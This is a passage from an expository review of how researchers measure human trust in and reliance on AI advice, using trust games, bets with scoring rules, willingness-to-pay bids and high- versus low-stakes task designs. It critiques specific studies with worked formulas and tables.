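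Measuring risk attitudes with a lottery may not correct for this. In *Trust and risk revisited*, Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues report no clear evidence that people's lottery choices are related to how much they trust others. They argue that giving up control to a person differs from betting on a random device. An AI partner may be closer to the random device, and the program used by Schniter and colleagues drew its returns at random. Lottery choices might therefore predict trust in an AI better than they predict trust in a person. Researchers could test this by giving the same people both kinds of partner.

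### Vulnerability without advice

The game makes people vulnerable, which many researchers consider a condition for trust. But it contains no advice that could be right or wrong, so the measures of good and bad switches cannot be calculated from it. Nor can the 100-trial example be used to calculate how much the bank employee would send. They might send the AI all 100 points because they expect it to return half, but still reject its loan recommendations because they think it predicts defaults badly. Another employee might follow every recommendation but send nothing to an AI described as maximising its own points.

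A researcher can still ask whether sending the money was a good bet, as in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where ChatGPT returned little. But the answer concerns the AI's generosity, not people's ability to recognise when its advice is wrong. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* similarly criticises trust games in general for reducing trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs.

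In an investment game, people can lose all the money they send to an AI, whereas they risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they trust it. They also choose how much to send, so a single round can distinguish someone who sends 20 points from someone who sends 80, while a single decision to accept or reject a recommendation gives only a yes or no. The same rules work with a human partner, so researchers can compare their results with decades of earlier studies. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020), which used the game with partners described as robots or AI, cites evidence that behaviour in the game correlates with trust, though it acknowledges that definitions of trust vary widely.

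The stake can be work instead of money. Lu's *Adapted trust game* describes a version by Herse and others (2021) in which participants play with an artificial assistant called Assisto before classifying a set of images. They begin with ten points, and each point they hold at the end removes one image from the set. Any points they give to Assisto triple, and it then returns none, some or all of them. If participants give away all ten and get 15 back, they have 15 fewer images to classify. If they get nothing back, they have to classify the whole set. Misplaced trust leads to extra work, which matters less to people who don't mind the task.

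Herse and colleagues wanted to know whether people's behaviour in the game could predict how much they would trust an agent when they later worked with it. To test this for advice, the later task would have to include both right and wrong recommendations and record people's initial answers. Researchers could then check whether people who gave Assisto more points also switched to an AI's answer more often, including when that answer was wrong.

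## Bets on whether the AI is right

People's earnings in a betting game depend on whether the AI's answer is right, while in an investment game they depend on how much the AI gives back. The betting game is closer to the task of a bank employee who has to judge whether an AI's rating of a loan application is right.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used bets to study what happens after an AI is confidently wrong. Each of their 297 participants saw about 60 questions, each with the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. In an example from the paper, the AI is asked which painting was discovered in a hidden vault in 2020 and answers "The Forgotten Masterpiece" with 91% confidence.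 A participant who judges this right and bets 8 cents wins 8 cents if the answer is correct.

The questions were about invented facts because participants had looked up the answers when the researchers tried real trivia. Participants therefore had little basis for their bets except the AI's stated confidence and their experience with it.

The researchers used a program to simulate the AI. In ordinary trials, its answers were right 70% of the time, and it displayed a confidence of 45–85% for right answers and 20–55% for wrong ones. Participants could judge about 91% of answers correctly by treating an answer as right whenever the confidence was at least 45%. This rule fails only for wrong answers with a confidence between 45% and 55%, which make up about 9% of trials.

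### After a run of confident errors

A control group saw only ordinary trials. A second group saw ten ordinary trials, then five wrong AI answers shown with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary trials. The second group's bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and its members judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%.

The gap in correct judgements is less impressive than it looks, because these averages appear to cover the whole session, including the five misleading answers. Anyone who relied on the stated confidence would have misjudged all five, which alone would reduce a rate of 89% over 60 questions to about 82%.

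Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of misleading answers and reported results separately for the last 20 questions, which came long after the errors had stopped.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question, from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
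| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

After five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as the control group but still bet 1.5 cents less, so their lower earnings late in the session came mostly from betting too little. Correct judgements didn't fall steadily as the number of errors rose, probably because each group had only 27 to 39 people.

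The researchers also compared each person's bets before and after the misleading answers. One misleading answer made no significant difference (p = 0.24). Three lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven and nine had no larger effect than five.

Another group saw five correct answers with a stated confidence of only 10–40%. Their bets also fell significantly compared with the control group's, but less than after confident errors. They then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Underconfidence therefore reduced earnings almost as much as overconfidence did.

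Confident errors on one type of question also lowered bets on the other type. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type and by 0.5 cents on the other. A similar carry-over between tasks appeared in the delegation experiments.

### What a bet reveals

Dhuliawala and colleagues use the size of the bet as a proxy for trust in the AI. But participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a large bet could reflect either trust or distrust.

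One participant in the published *trust intervention* dataset saw the AI make a series of confident errors on mathematics questions. They lost 8 cents and then 10 cents by betting that answers with 72% and 94% confidence were right. They then bet 4, 4 and 10 cents that the next three confident answers were wrong, and won each time. The participant relied on the AI's answer in the first 10-cent bet but rejected it in the second.

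One solution is to count bets against the AI as negative. Suppose one person bets 8 cents on each of 100 trials, 60 times that the AI is right and 40 times that it is wrong, while another bets 5 cents each time that it is right. The first person's average bet is higher, but it falls to 1.6 cents when bets against the AI count as negative.

Under the rule described above, even the control group should have judged about a fifth of the AI's answers wrong and bet against them. A large bet against an answer with 23% confidence suggests that the person trusts the AI's confidence rating, even though they reject its answer. The average bet in this experiment therefore measures how sure people were of their own judgements, which depended on how well they thought the confidence ratings worked.

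#### Why anyone would bet 5 cents

The size of a bet also says less about how sure people are than one might expect. In the published trials, a correct judgement adds the bet to the participant's balance and an incorrect one subtracts it. If *b* is the bet and *p* is the probability that the person's judgement is correct, then:

expected gain = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*b* = *b*(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.6, each extra cent bet adds 0.2 cents to the expected gain. If *p* is 0.9, it adds 0.8 cents. In both cases, someone who wants to earn as much as possible on average should bet the full 10 cents. Participants choose which side to bet on, so they should bet the maximum unless they think both sides are equally likely.

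The one exception to this payoff rule is that the balance can't fall below zero. A participant who has no money yet can't lose any, so they should bet the maximum even on a pure guess.

The average bet of 7 cents in the control group therefore needs another explanation, possibly that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, had 13 people judge whether briefly shown strings of letters were words, then bet either 50 pence or a larger amount on being right. When the larger amount was £10 instead of £1, participants chose it less often after correct judgements, although they recognised the words equally well. In the model that best fitted their choices, losses had 2.74 times the weight of gains on average.

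If losses counted 2.74 times as much as gains in the game with 10-cent bets, people should bet nothing when they are less than 73% sure and the maximum when they are more sure than that. Simple loss aversion can explain bets of zero, but not bets of 5 cents. More complicated attitudes to risk could explain the 5-cent bets, but many people probably treat the bet as a rating scale, with 5 cents meaning "fairly sure".

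Habit also seems to affect how much people bet. Dhuliawala and colleagues trained statistical models to predict each bet. In one model, the person's average earlier bet accounted for 63% of total predictor importance, and the AI's stated confidence for 31%. A person's average bet may also reflect what they have learned about the AI.

Recent losses can change bets without changing confidence. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’* (Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark, 2014), students predicted red or black on a simulated roulette wheel. In one experiment, 39 students bet on each prediction, and their bets rose as their losing streaks got longer. In two others, with 40 students each, participants rated their confidence instead of betting, and streaks had no reliable effect on their ratings. The students who raised their bets were apparently trying to win back their losses. Someone might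 likewise bet more on the next question after an AI makes a confident error, even though they now trust the AI less.

Researchers can still use bets to compare groups. Random assignment should spread cautious and bold bettors evenly across the groups, so the misleading answers probably did cause the lower bets. But the misleading answers also cost participants money, which may have made some people more cautious regardless of what they thought of the AI.

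People and language models sometimes bet more when they are more confident, even when the payoff rule gives them no reason to. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), models bet invented coins on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000. A researcher would still have to check how often bets of each size were right before converting them into probabilities.

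### Payoff rules that reveal beliefs

A small change to the game would make the best bet depend on how sure the person is. Suppose participants also pay a fee of *b*²/20 cents, whether they win or lose. The expected gain becomes:

*b*(2*p* − 1) − *b*²/20

This is highest where its slope with respect to *b* is zero, which means that 2*p* − 1 − *b*/10 = 0. The best bet is therefore:

*b* = 10(2*p* − 1)

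A researcher can reverse the formula to find *p*, which is 0.5 + *b*/20.

| Bet | Result if the judgement is correct | Result if it is incorrect | Best bet if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 cents | +1.8 | −2.2 | 60% |
| 5 cents | +3.75 | −6.25 | 75% |
| 8 cents | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90% |
| 10 cents | +5 | −15 | 100% |

Raising the bet from 8 to 10 cents adds 0.2 cents to a win but 3.8 cents to a loss, so it is worthwhile only for someone at least 95% sure.

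Dhuliawala and colleagues did not charge such a fee, so the formula does not apply to their results. It would turn the average bets of 7 and 5 cents into probabilities of 85% and 75%, but under the actual rules the best bet at either probability was 10 cents.

The game with the fee is a version of the quadratic scoring rule. Instead of betting, participants can state *p* directly and receive 5 − 20(1 − *p*)² cents if their judgement is correct and 5 − 20*p*² cents if it is not. At 90%, they receive 4.8 or −11.2 cents, the same as with a bet of 8 cents. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines a payment rule as "proper" if reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise the expected payment. The quadratic rule is proper, but the original betting game isn't.

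#### Removing the effect of risk attitudes

Even a proper rule works only if people maximise their expected payment. In the game with the fee, someone who is 90% sure but minds losses twice as much as they value gains would bet about 6.4 cents instead of 8. The researcher would wrongly conclude that they were only 82% sure.

Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, describe a method that avoids this problem. Participants hold a ticket that pays a prize if their judgement is correct. They state the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap the ticket for a lottery with the same prize. The computer then draws a chance at random. If it is higher than the one they stated, they play a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise they keep the ticket.

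Suppose someone is 80% sure that an AI's answer is right. If they name 60% and the computer draws 70%, they swap an 80% chance of the prize for a 70% chance. If they name 90% and the computer draws 85%, they keep their 80% chance and miss an 85% chance. They do best by naming 80%. Since they either win the same prize or get nothing, their attitude to risk doesn't matter.

Massoni and colleagues compared the lottery method with the quadratic rule and an unpaid rating in an experiment where 113 students judged which of two circles contained more dots. A statistical model predicted how confident each student should have been, given how well they could see the difference. Confidence measured by the lottery method fitted these predictions best. This result may not apply to AI advice, because the students could see how hard it was to compare the circles, but people using an AI may have no clear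 idea how likely it is to be right.

#### Beliefs before and after AI advice

Later experiments on AI advice have paid people for accurate beliefs. In the photograph experiment from *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people estimated the chance that someone was over 21 before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. A quadratic score set each participant's chance of winning a bonus, not the size of the bonus. In theory, this removes the effect of risk attitudes.

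Participants' beliefs moved towards the AI's recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points, but hardly moved if they already leaned far enough towards it. On average, participants stopped updating when their initial belief in "over 21" was above 62% and the AI recommended "over 21", or below 31% and it recommended "under 21". The pattern was less clear for individuals, and only 47% of participants passed the test for such a threshold. Switch rates miss any confidence that people gain when the AI agrees with them, but participants apparently gained little here.

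Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a strong initial opinion. Bayes' rule implies that they should have changed a strong opinion less than an uncertain one, if the AI's reliability is known and doesn't depend on the photograph. A recommendation from an AI that is right 80% of the time should raise a 50% belief in the recommended answer to 80%, but a 5% belief only to 17%. People who didn't know how accurate the AI was might reasonably have deferred to it when it contradicted them. But participants who had been told about its accuracy showed the same pattern, so missing information can't fully explain it.

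Researchers can also ask people how accurate they think an AI is overall. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases, depending on the group, and the researchers told only some participants how accurate it was.

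Participants who didn't know that they had the 20% AI were less accurate with it than alone, while those who knew relied on it less and avoided this drop in accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked about beliefs both with and without payment. They concluded that people relied too much on the weaker AIs because they expected these AIs to be better than they were. A switch rate could have shown how often people followed bad advice, but not that mistaken expectations were the likely reason. Comparisons between the three AIs are less reliable, because each came with different transcripts and people paired with the 20% AI guessed worse than chance on their own.

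### Paying to use an AI

Researchers can also measure how much people would pay for an AI's help. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, and received 50 cents if it succeeded.

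The experiment used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which the computer draws a random price after each bid. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys use of the tool at that price. The best bid is therefore exactly what using the tool is worth to the participant. Someone who values it at 30 cents would miss a gain of 5 cents by bidding 20 when the price is 25, and would overpay by 5 cents by bidding 40 when the price is 35.

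For someone who cares only about expected earnings, the best bid is 50 cents multiplied by the probability that the tool will succeed. The bids therefore imply a probability, which the table compares with the success rate participants had seen.

| Failures in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Implied probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
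| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

The number of failures significantly affected bids, but when the success rate fell by 40 percentage points, the probability of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. People who had seen nine successes bid as if the tool would succeed about half the time.

This doesn't prove that they underestimated it. Cautious people bid less than the expected value because they would be paying for a reward they might not get. Participants may also have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, or lowered their bids to account for the effort. Anthis and colleagues can use the differences between groups as evidence about reliance, but the amounts reflect all these considerations, not just beliefs about the tool.

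The study also tested whether failures on easy diagrams lowered bids more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, and the difference was not significant.

Participants in that experiment could earn the 50 cents only by using the tool. When people can also answer by themselves, the value of advice depends on how much it improves their decisions, so a low bid for advice is weak evidence of distrust. The person in the 100-trial example is right 60% of the time alone and 74% with advice. If each right answer earned 50 cents, the advice would be worth 7 cents per question to them (0.14 × 50). Someone who was already right 80% of the time might trust the same AI just as much but refuse to pay because they would gain nothing from its advice.

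Bids for a general AI service measure reliance even less directly. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people for the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four AI assistants. One assistant would be picked at random, and anyone who had bid enough for it would get access at the researchers' cost price. This made it in people's interest to bid truthfully, but they might value an assistant because it was pleasant to talk to, even if they wouldn't follow its advice. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants bid up to $15 for access to the AI model whose writing they preferred, but according to the paper, they had only weak incentives to bid truthfully.

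A simpler method is to offer advice at a fixed fee and count how many people take it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, participants judged whether written statements were true, and some could request an algorithm's prediction. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants didn't know that the algorithm was right 67% of the time, and its predictions were either free or cost a small fee. Only a minority requested predictions, but those who did almost always followed them.

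Most participants didn't rely on the algorithm at all, but a researcher who looked only at those who requested a prediction would find nearly complete reliance. People who request advice may also be unusually willing to follow it. The experiment therefore randomly varied whether participants could choose to get the algorithm's advice, which helps separate the effect of the advice from differences between people who want it and people who don't.

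## High-stakes and low-stakes versions of a task

A bank employee who approves a bad loan can cost the bank thousands of dollars, while a participant who makes the same mistake in an experiment usually loses a few cents or nothing. Some researchers therefore run a task with higher and lower stakes and compare how much people rely on the AI in each version. Stakes are what participants gain or lose by their decisions, whether real or only described.

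### How researchers raise the stakes

The simplest way to raise the stakes of a task is to pay a larger bonus for each right answer. Researchers can also deduct money for wrong answers, pay a bonus only to people whose accuracy passes a threshold, or tell a story in which mistakes have serious consequences, such as a patient's death.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI. Bonuses appeared in 52 of the papers, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount, and only a few varied it to see its effect. Yin and colleagues varied the amount in their speed-dating experiment and found that it made no difference to how much people followed the model, at least within the small range they tried.

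Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined how 46 user studies created risk. About 78% included some form of risk. Participants gained or lost points in 46% of the studies, and their pay depended on their performance in 22%. Only one study used an inherently dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. Studies without any of these either assumed that people would behave realistically because a task such as driving is risky in real life, or didn't discuss risk. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that people in such studies can hardly be said to have shown trust, since they lost nothing by relying on a bad system.

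### What should change when the stakes rise

Suppose a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *l*, and an answer has probability *p* of being right.

expected payoff = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* = *p*(*g* + *l*) − *l*

Higher stakes alone are no reason to rely on an AI more or less. The payoff rises with *p*, so the more probable answer is the best choice whatever *g* and *l* are. In the 100-trial example, someone who knows only how often they and the AI are right should follow the AI in every disagreement, whether a right answer earns one cent or $1,000. This holds even for someone who dislikes risk or losses, because both answers lead to the same two outcomes and the good one is more likely with the AI's answer.

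They can be a reason to work harder. If checking the case raises the probability of a right answer by Δ and costs *c* in time and effort, it is worthwhile when:

Δ(*g* + *l*) > *c*

Suppose a bank employee can raise the chance of a right decision from 75% to 85% by checking an applicant's bank statements, and would pay $5 to avoid the work. Checking is worthwhile only if *g* + *l* is more than $50. It might reveal a mistake by the AI, which could lower reliance, or a mistake by the employee, which could raise it. If people respond to higher stakes by checking more, and the checks work, both RAIR and RSR should rise, but the overall switch rate could rise or fall.

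Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, weigh effort against accuracy in the same way as the earlier rule for delegation, but add a cost for wrong answers. People should accept the AI's answer instead of working out their own when:

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Someone who is right 80% of the time and values the effort at 3 cents should accept the answer of any AI that is at least 65% accurate if *g* + *l* is 20 cents, or at least 77% accurate if *g* + *l* is $1. In this model, higher stakes reduce reliance only on AIs that are less accurate than the person.

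In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus for choosing to work without an AI's suggestion changed how often people openly accepted the suggestion more than it changed how often they submitted the AI's answer. The 180 participants identified objects in distorted images with the AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence for a right answer and 3 pence more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The first group accepted the AI's suggestion outright on 51% of images, and the second group did so on 13%. But people in the second group often chose to solve the image themselves and then entered the AI's answer (45%, compared with 17% in the first group), and some admitted that they did it for the bonus.

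A third group could earn 6 pence extra for solving an image, but only when the AI's confidence was low. This group's accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.3% in the group without such a bonus. Holstein and colleagues report this difference as highly significant. But with 60 people per group, a standardised difference of 0.09 would normally be far from significant, so their method of weighting the data probably made the result look more precise than it was. The fall in reliance was large enough to remain significant despite this problem.

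#### Declining to answer

Some tasks let people say "I don't know". If that costs and earns nothing, they should answer only when the expected payoff is positive, which means:

*p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

| Right answer earns | Wrong answer costs | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0 | 0% |
| 10 cents | 10 cents | 50% |
| $10 | $10 | 50% |
| 10 cents | 30 cents | 75% |

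Multiplying both gains and losses by 100 leaves the threshold at 50%, so people who maximise their expected payoff should decline more often only if losses grow relative to gains. Loss aversion raises the threshold, as it does for bets on whether the AI is right.

#### When one error is worse than another

When one error is worse than the other, as in the earlier flight-booking example, the best decision may not match the more probable outcome. If a loan earns the bank $1,000 when the applicant repays and loses $9,000 when the applicant defaults, the same formula gives a lending threshold of a 90% chance of repayment. The employee should therefore refuse an applicant who is 80% likely to repay.

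A larger bonus for every right answer keeps the two kinds of error equally costly, but a story about serious consequences often makes one kind sound much worse than the other.

### Diagnosing an invented disease

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) combined a story with a larger bonus and a stricter accuracy threshold. The 52 online participants looked at "X-rays" of computer-generated creatures made of eight blocks and diagnosed an invented bone disease if they found at least two symptoms from a list. They judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendations. The AI was a real image classifier that was right on 28 of the 40.

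| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 28 |
| Bonus offered | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Lower limit for a partial bonus | 60% | 75% |
| Story | Mild disease, low-risk treatment | Life-threatening disease, invasive treatment, warning on screen |

All participants received £4.50 in the end, but they didn't know this while they were working.

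Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to take longer, trust the AI less, diagnose more accurately and overrely less. With the AI's help, the group did take longer, but it was no more accurate and rated its trust in the AI about the same. It also overrelied more, meaning it gave the wrong diagnosis in a larger share of the 12 cases where the AI was wrong.

The evidence for more overreliance is weak. The median RSR was 0.33 in the raised-stakes group and 0.42 in the other group, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.054). The overreliance difference was significant, but it had the same effect size as the RSR difference (0.27), so its p-value must have been just below the usual threshold. The longer deliberation is also less certain than it appears, because the reported effect size of 0.44 would normally give a p-value of about 0.12 in groups this small.

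Neither group seemed able to tell good advice from bad. People in the low-stakes group changed their diagnosis in a median of about 61% of disagreements when the AI was right and 58% when it was wrong. In the raised-stakes group, both medians were 67%. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because the "initial" answers came from a separate round and people may judge a difficult X-ray differently the second time.

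In Johnson's study, taking longer went with better odds of keeping a right answer in the low-stakes group, but not in the high-stakes group. Taking one standard deviation longer multiplied those odds by 3.09 when stakes were low. Raised stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, and 3.09 × 0.32 is about 1, meaning no effect. These estimates don't support Johnson's conclusion that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The experimenter also didn't control how long people took, and they may have taken longer over X-rays they found hard.

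#### Three changes at once

The bonus, the threshold and the story all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Their effects may even have offset one another.

A participant who followed the AI on every X-ray would have been right 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank evenly to nothing at the lower limit, that participant would have earned £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. The stricter threshold therefore gave participants a good reason to look for the AI's mistakes. Between the two limits, each additional right answer was worth 25 pence at low stakes and 75 pence at raised stakes. Below the lower limit, an additional right answer was worth nothing, so participants who doubted they could reach 75% had little financial reason to try.

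The story may instead have led people to diagnose the deadly disease whenever they were in doubt, because they worried about missing it. They would then accept the AI's false alarms and reject its false reassurances, and the overreliance score combines the two. The invasive treatment would have discouraged false alarms, so the story's effect is even harder to predict.

It isn't clear that the raised-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Both groups gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 when asked how important the diagnoses were (p = 0.69). Either the story and the bonus had little effect on how important the diagnoses seemed, or the ratings were too close to the maximum to show a difference.

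### Experiments in which incentives reduced reliance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that financial stakes made people use an AI less. The researchers varied the stakes in three studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to an AI's advice, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that language models tend to invent. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

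| Study | AI advice | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes | Right, no stakes | Right, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | Yes | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | Yes | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | Yes | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to see the advice. They requested it on fewer questions when money was at stake (4.9 versus 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 versus 5.3 in Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments). In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. In all three studies, stakes increased the share of right answers among people with AI advice.

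But even with money at risk, participants with AI advice answered "I don't know" to at most 8% of questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people gave this answer, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

With equal gains and losses, people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In Study 2, participants with stakes and AI advice answered 17% of questions correctly and 81% incorrectly, and declined 2%, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those with stakes but no AI lost only 1.3 cents, and declining every question would have lost nothing. The participants with AI advice rated their average confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so if they meant this as a probability, they expected to gain by answering. Their mistake was to believe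 the AI, and the 10-cent payment gave them no way to know that it was making things up.

The advice was nearly always wrong, so anything that made people use it less would have raised their accuracy. These studies therefore can't show whether stakes helped people tell good advice from bad. The money may also have encouraged participants to look for answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record.

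In one experiment from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 450 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group got no feedback and no money for right answers.

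| When participants consulted the chatbot | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants with financial incentives and feedback followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, so they had become better at telling right from wrong advice. The incentives may not have caused this improvement, because feedback alone could have revealed that the chatbot made mistakes. Shaw and Nave did not test incentives and feedback separately.

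#### Checking a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied the bonus without adding feedback or a new scenario. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. In the experiment on stakes, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per maze in one half of the session and 50 cents per maze in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents.

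The size of the two bonuses helps explain this result. The AI in these experiments was right about 80% of the time, so a perfect check would raise the chance of a right answer by about 20 percentage points. That increase was worth 0.2 cents with the smaller bonus and 10 cents with the larger one. The standard pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so the gain from a check equaled the pay for less than a second in the low-bonus mazes and about 30 seconds in the high-bonus mazes.

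Each person apparently saw only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level. Comparing the same people at both levels partly makes up for this small number, but it also makes the difference between the bonuses obvious to them, which may have enlarged the effect.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer while keeping the bonus the same. When people saw only the suggested exit, they overrelied more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, where tracing a route unaided takes longest. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following the directions is almost as much work as solving the maze. Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

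Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice that depends on the effort and benefits of checking the AI's advice. Their results fit well with the formula for checking, since people checked more when a right answer was worth more and when checking was easier.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that checking helps more in some tasks than in others. Anyone who carefully follows a path through a maze will find out whether it crosses a wall. Someone who rereads a reasoning puzzle may notice the catch. But the participants in Johnson's experiment had just learned to recognise the symptoms of an imaginary disease, and the medians suggest that they couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. If Δ is close to zero, a larger bonus may lead people to spend more time on their decisions without improving them.

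That would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why overreliance rose. Johnson suggests that people under pressure and unsure of their own judgement may defer to the AI, perhaps because it lets them share the responsibility. The experiment didn't test this. With 52 participants and results so close to the threshold of significance, chance is also a serious possibility.

How participants are paid may matter too. Vasconcelos et al. and Marcoccia et al. attached money to each answer, so participants could see what a mistake would cost. In Johnson's experiment, the bonus depended on accuracy over the whole task, so one more error might have cost 75 pence or nothing.

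Stories alone don't give a consistent answer either. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people avoided algorithms more often when a decision had more serious consequences, even though the algorithm was more likely to succeed. This is the opposite of what Johnson found. But the decisions differed in more than seriousness, so people may have avoided algorithms for other reasons, such as a dislike of self-driving cars or dating platforms. A follow-up, *When it really matters* (2024), accepts this criticism and compares two situations that differ only in how severe the consequences could be.

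To test the effect of a bonus, researchers could vary the bonus, the threshold and the story separately while keeping the AI and the cases the same, and record participants' initial answers to calculate RAIR and RSR. They could also make the AI's mistakes easy to find for some participants and hard for others. If the effort of checking explains the conflicting results, a larger bonus should raise both scores when mistakes are easy to find and have little effect when they are hard to find.

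## Measuring reliance in chatbot conversations and outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gave one answer, and participants could adopt it, reject it or move towards it. When a bank employee discusses a loan application with a chatbot, however, the chatbot might list reasons for and against the loan, answer follow-up questions and draft a letter to the applicant. The employee might use some of this and ignore the rest.

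Ibrahim and colleagues explain why the older measures fit such conversations poorly. A conversation has no single decision point, so researchers can't cleanly separate the person's views before the advice from their views afterwards. The chatbot's answers can also be partly right. If the employee accepts its argument but rejects its recommendation, it isn't clear whether that counts as reliance. People also ask chatbots about careers and relationships, where there is no known correct answer, so researchers can't calculate RAIR and RSR.

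### Comparing texts

For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the edit distance between a person's draft and their final text. One version counts words:

normalised edit distance = fewest words to insert, delete or replace ÷ words in the longer text

Suppose an employee's draft reads "The bank should approve this loan". After talking to a chatbot, the employee changes it to "The bank should not approve this loan". Only one word was inserted, so the distance is 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14. A colleague starts with the same draft and, after talking to the chatbot, changes it to "The bank ought to grant this application". That takes four edits, so the distance is 0.57. The colleague's distance is four times as large, even though the colleague only changed the wording and the first employee reversed the recommendation.

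Ibrahim and colleagues also propose comparing the meanings of the two texts. A program that does this should rate the reworded text as similar to the original, but it might also rate the two opposite recommendations as similar because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Neither method shows that the chatbot caused the changes, since people also revise drafts on their own. A comparison group that revised without a chatbot would help separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary revision.

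### Counting planted errors

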